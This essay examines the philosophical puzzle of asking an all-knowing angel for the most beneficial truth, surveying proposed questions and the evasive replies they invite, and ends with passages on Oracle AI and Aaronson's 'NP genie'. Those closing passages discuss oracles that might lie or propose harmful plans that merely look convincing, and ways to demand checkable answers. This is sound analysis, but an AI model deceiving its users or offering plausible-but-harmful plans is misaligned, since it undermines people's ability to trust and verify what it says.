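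A commenter on Baez's post compares the angel's original reply to an evasion. Suppose we ask the angel which slip of paper he will write the tallest person's name on, hoping to see the name, and he answers, "The one on which I will write the tallest person's name." Shulman rejects the comparison because there is obviously more to learn about the slip but not about the circular pair. The pair would be a useless answer however the angel described it, unlike Mark Twain, who is a useless answer only under the wrong description.

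Sider saw the problem with his own question and suggested in a footnote that the philosophers should ask for a "canonical name" of the proposition. He doesn't define the term, but the idea is to fix in advance how the angel must refer to things. A number's canonical name could be its ordinary decimal numeral, which rules out "the number I'm thinking of". For a proposition, it could be an English sentence that states it, using words in their usual senses, which rules out "Al", "Bill" and the rest. The canonical name of a solution to world hunger is harder to specify. "Make sure that everybody has enough to eat" is a plain English sentence, and an unhelpful angel might say that it describes the solution.

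### Whether "the solution is the solution" is an answer

The philosophers could object that the emptiest of these replies are not answers, and that the angel would therefore break his promise by giving one. Wasserman and Whitcomb consider this objection, which assumes that an answer has to remove somebody's ignorance. They reply that answers often don't, because the listener is stupid or already knows. For example, a person can answer a question from God, who already knows the answer.

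Someone can answer a question from God without telling God anything new, so an answer need not inform the one who hears it. But the same answer would still inform a listener who didn't already know it. "The author of *Huckleberry Finn* is the author of *Huckleberry Finn*" would not tell anyone who wrote the book, so the example of God doesn't show that this sentence is an answer.

Yunji Ellen Shi objects in *The Paradoxical Question* that if such replies were answers, anybody could truthfully answer every question by saying that the answer to the question is the answer to the question. People sometimes give a true answer by luck, but this method would never fail, which Shi finds absurd. Wasserman and Whitcomb could accept the conclusion and say that answering a question truthfully is easy, while answering it informatively takes knowledge. But that is a strange use of the word "answer". Most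 teachers would say that a pupil who wrote "The capital of Peru is the capital of Peru" in an exam had not answered the question at all.

Some theories of what questions mean support Shi here. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question meaning = resolution conditions*, describes a family of theories that sort possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) into groups. Two worlds are in the same group if the question has the same true and complete answer in both. If the question is who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, the worlds in which Twain wrote it form one group and those in which Herman Melville wrote it form another. A complete answer identifies the group that contains the actual world. A tautology is true in every world, so it doesn't rule out any group.

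Even if Shi is right about tautologies, the angel can still give the philosophers a useless answer by saying "Al". On one common view of names, "Al wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" has the same content as "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", so it picks out the right group of worlds. Shi argues that "Al" is a truthful answer only if the angel adds that Al is Mark Twain, which would make the answer useful. But if "Al" is the angel's name for Twain, the answer is true whether or not the philosophers know that.

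### Relying on the angel to cooperate

Varzi thinks it may be fair to assume that the angel will follow the ordinary rules of conversation. He appeals to the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, under which speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. If a traveller asks how to get to the station and a passer-by says "Take the road that leads to the station", the reply is true but breaks the principle, because both of them know what the traveller wants. Varzi says that an angel, as opposed to an evil spirit, would not answer this way.

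Varzi also points out that an angel might follow all of Grice's rules and still deliver the answer disastrously, since nobody knows how angels normally speak. The angel might take *n* minutes over the first half of the first question on his list, 2*n* minutes over the next quarter, 4*n* over the next eighth, and so on, never finishing it. If *n* is 1 and the question has 100 letters, the philosophers will hear 99 of them in just over two hours. They could easily guess the last letter, but they would never hear the answer that follows the question. He also imagines an angel who writes in bigger and bigger handwriting on an infinite sheet of paper, and one who speaks so loudly that the sound kills everyone on Earth.

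To reduce these risks, Varzi changes the question one last time. The philosopher now asks what the list would sound like if the philosopher read it aloud. Varzi reasons that in the nearest possible world where this happens (the one most like ours), the philosopher reads at a sensible speed and volume.

That is doubtful if the list is as long as it is likely to be. No human being could finish reading 10⁴⁰ truths, so the nearest possible world in which somebody does is not very near ours, and the reader there may live for an immense time or speak too fast for anyone to follow. The new wording also describes how the philosopher would speak, and the angel could describe this in a deafening voice. Varzi admits that he still needs the angel to cooperate, because it might otherwise reply that the reading would sound "like a pedantic philosopher talking about a lot of important stuff".

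### Making an unhelpful reply false

Wasserman and Whitcomb look for a question that works even if the angel does not want to help. Since he will not say anything false, they want a question to which every unhelpful reply would be false. They define a maximally beneficial experience as one of the most beneficial that the angel could now give people by telling them something. They then ask him to name something such that telling them something about it would give them a maximally beneficial experience.

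Suppose that he tries the old trick, calls some suitable thing "Darrel", and replies "Darrel".

1. In reply to this question, "Darrel" means that if the angel were to tell the philosophers something about Darrel, that telling would give them a maximally beneficial experience.
2. By saying this, the angel has told them something about Darrel, namely that it meets the condition.
3. So if the reply is true, what he has just told them gives them a maximally beneficial experience.
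4. It plainly doesn't, because all they have heard is a name that means nothing to them.
5. The reply is therefore false, and a truthful angel cannot give it.

Step 3 depends on how "if it were" statements work. On the standard account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true only if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. No world is closer to the actual world than the actual world, so if A is actually true and C is actually false, the statement is false. The step is also an example of modus ponens, the inference from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C". The survey chapter *Conditionals* calls this arguably the most central inference of its kind, though it notes supposed counterexamples.

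Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, defends another account, on which such a statement can be true despite some exceptions, as long as they are not too widespread. On this account, "Darrel" might be a true reply if nearly everything the angel could say about Darrel would do enormous good, even though the angel's actual words would not. The philosophers could probably avoid the problem by asking for something such that the angel's actual reply to this very question will give them a maximally beneficial experience. "Darrel" would then be false on either account.

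Their question also deals with most of Varzi's worries about delivery, because it covers the act of telling as well as what the angel says. A reply that killed everybody would not be beneficial, so it would be false. The endlessly slow angel is harder to rule out, because if he never finishes a sentence, he never says anything false. The philosophers could object only that he promised them an answer.

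Wasserman and Whitcomb's question asks for a beneficial experience, which need not involve learning anything. They suggest that the angel might respond with a detailed plan for ending world hunger or advice on living a happy life, but if a few consoling words would do people more good than any plan, the angel could give them those instead. This would be no loss on Sider's measure, which counts only benefit, but philosophers who hoped to learn something important might be disappointed.

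### When there is always something better to say

The angel might also truthfully reply, "I'm sorry, there is no such thing." Wasserman and Whitcomb describe two ways this could happen. In the first, nothing the angel could say would help, so no other question would do any better. In the second, for everything he could tell people about, there is something else that would benefit them more, so nothing is the most beneficial. The philosophers then get only an apology, when a different question could have gotten them something wonderful.

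The philosophers therefore ask the angel to name something "very very beneficial" to hear about if nothing would be maximally beneficial. But he will apologise again if the best he can offer is merely "very beneficial", and they may have settled for too little if he could offer something "very very very beneficial".

Their final question has three clauses. They write "v₁ beneficial" for "very beneficial", "v₂ beneficial" for "very very beneficial", and so on. They let *x* be the factorial of the largest natural number that anyone has referred to so far. (The factorial of 5, for example, is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.) The angel should name something such that his telling people about it would give them:

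1. a maximally beneficial experience;
2. if nothing would do that, an experience more beneficial than a vₓ beneficial one;
3. if nothing would do that either, a vₙ beneficial experience, where *n* is the largest number up to *x* for which he can provide one.

The third clause means that the philosophers will never get an apology merely because they sought a better experience than the angel can provide. If v₃ beneficial experiences are the best the angel can provide, they will get one.

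They may still be asking for too little. If there is no limit to how much good the angel could do, he can satisfy the second clause with anything above vₓ, so a larger *x* would have guaranteed more. The factorial of the factorial would be better, and the factorial of that would be better still. Wasserman and Whitcomb conclude that such questions form an endless series, each better than the last, and that the later ones are better than any question outside the series. There is then no best question, which fits their first solution to Sider's Paradox.

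Wasserman and Whitcomb offer two views of what to ask if every question is worse than some other, without choosing between them. On the first, the philosophers face something like a moral dilemma, in which whatever they ask is the wrong thing to ask, though a question with a huge *x* would make the mistake much less serious. On the second, any question far enough along the series is acceptable, even though later ones are slightly better. The second view seems more sensible. If a rich uncle offered to pay his niece any number of pounds she named, there would be no best number, but it would be odd to say that she had done wrong by naming a trillion.

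The problem may never arise in practice. Suppose that the angel has to finish his reply within a fixed time, even a million years, and that people can distinguish only finitely many sounds in that time. Then people could tell apart only finitely many replies. Unless unnoticeable differences matter, at least one of these replies must do as much good as any other. The first clause would then be enough, and the size of *x* would make no difference. This would help the philosophers in Sider's version of the story, because the full question has about 160 words and takes about a minute to say, while the first clause has 24 words and fits into fifteen seconds.

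### Truthfulness, helpfulness and knowledge

These proposals assume that the angel is truthful, helpful and knowledgeable. He is truthful if he never says anything he believes to be false, helpful if he tries to give people what they want from an answer, and knowledgeable if his beliefs about the subject are correct and complete.

| Request | Must he be truthful? | Must he be helpful? | What must he know? |
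|---|---|---|---|
| Sider's most beneficial truth | Yes | Yes | Which truth would do the most good |
| The same, by its canonical name | Yes | Only in how he delivers it | Which truth would do the most good |
| Varzi's final list | Yes | Yes | Every short answer, and how to rank them |
| Wasserman and Whitcomb's final question | Yes | No, if he finishes his reply | How anything he might say would affect people |

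Wasserman and Whitcomb don't need the angel to be helpful, but he must have extraordinary foresight. To know whether his reply is true, he has to predict how much it will benefit the people who hear it, and compare that with the benefit of every other reply he could give. An honest angel who was bad at predicting people could give useless advice while believing that nothing would benefit them more.

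Their question also wouldn't work on a liar. It makes unhelpful replies false, which only stops someone who refuses to say false things.

The puzzle came up in a discussion of oracles that might not be truthful. In Stuart Armstrong's *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* (2012), a thread on the web forum LessWrong, the Future of Humanity Institute invited suggestions for safe questions to ask an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. One commenter imagined asking which question they should ask, given their own values, and getting the same question back. Asking for the answer to the right question instead gets "42", much like the "seven" that worried Markosian's philosophers. Another commenter objected that this assumes only one question, when several were allowed, "which completely changes the game". The first agreed and said the analogy to the "Paradox of the Question" was just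 amusing.

Asking several questions does help a great deal if the oracle is truthful and must answer "yes" or "no". The philosophers could ask about the most beneficial message of up to a thousand characters, one letter at a time. Five yes-or-no questions can distinguish 32 possibilities, which is enough for 26 letters and a space, so 5,000 questions would spell out the whole message. The oracle could not answer "Al". But if it were willing to lie, it could spell out anything it liked. Other commenters in the thread therefore wanted answers that people could check, and one suggested asking for proofs that a machine could verify.

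In *The NP genie* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie that can only point people to ordinary evidence, which must convince any competent person without their having to trust the genie. He names it after NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In at most 1,000 characters of plain English, the genie might reveal where to find the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, or sketch a proof that experts could complete.

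A commenter, Ernest Davis, suggested asking for the smallest counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson said he was convinced enough that the hypothesis was true not to waste his question on it, and a proof released by Levent Alpöge in November 2026 confirmed that it was. People can accept the proof without trusting its source, because several independent programs have checked its 17 million lines of code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They can also know that the hypothesis is true before they understand why, as the communities are still looking forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas.

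Most questions are harder to check than mathematical ones. Another commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, pointed out that if people ask for a plan to solve climate change, the genie only has to find one that they will *expect* to work. A convincing plan can still fail, so a malicious genie could do a great deal of harm this way. He suggested also asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan was a bad idea.

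The genie also could not easily tell anyone what to ask. When a commenter proposed asking for the most difficult question it could answer, Aaronson tried to add the requirement that people could check the reply. They would have to verify the answer, verify that no harder question had a verifiable answer, and verify that this too was verifiable. He gave up before completing the requirement. Asking for the best question would raise a similar problem, since people would need evidence that no other question was better.

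If the genie offers no evidence, Aaronson concludes that none exists, which people may have no other way to learn. But they can conclude this only if they trust that the genie has looked everywhere and is hiding nothing. Even then, as Lou Scheffer noted in the comments, the evidence may exist but be too advanced for the person asking. Archimedes might have asked whether the circle can be squared with ruler and compass. It can't, but the proof relies on mathematics he didn't have, so the genie might have had nothing to show him.
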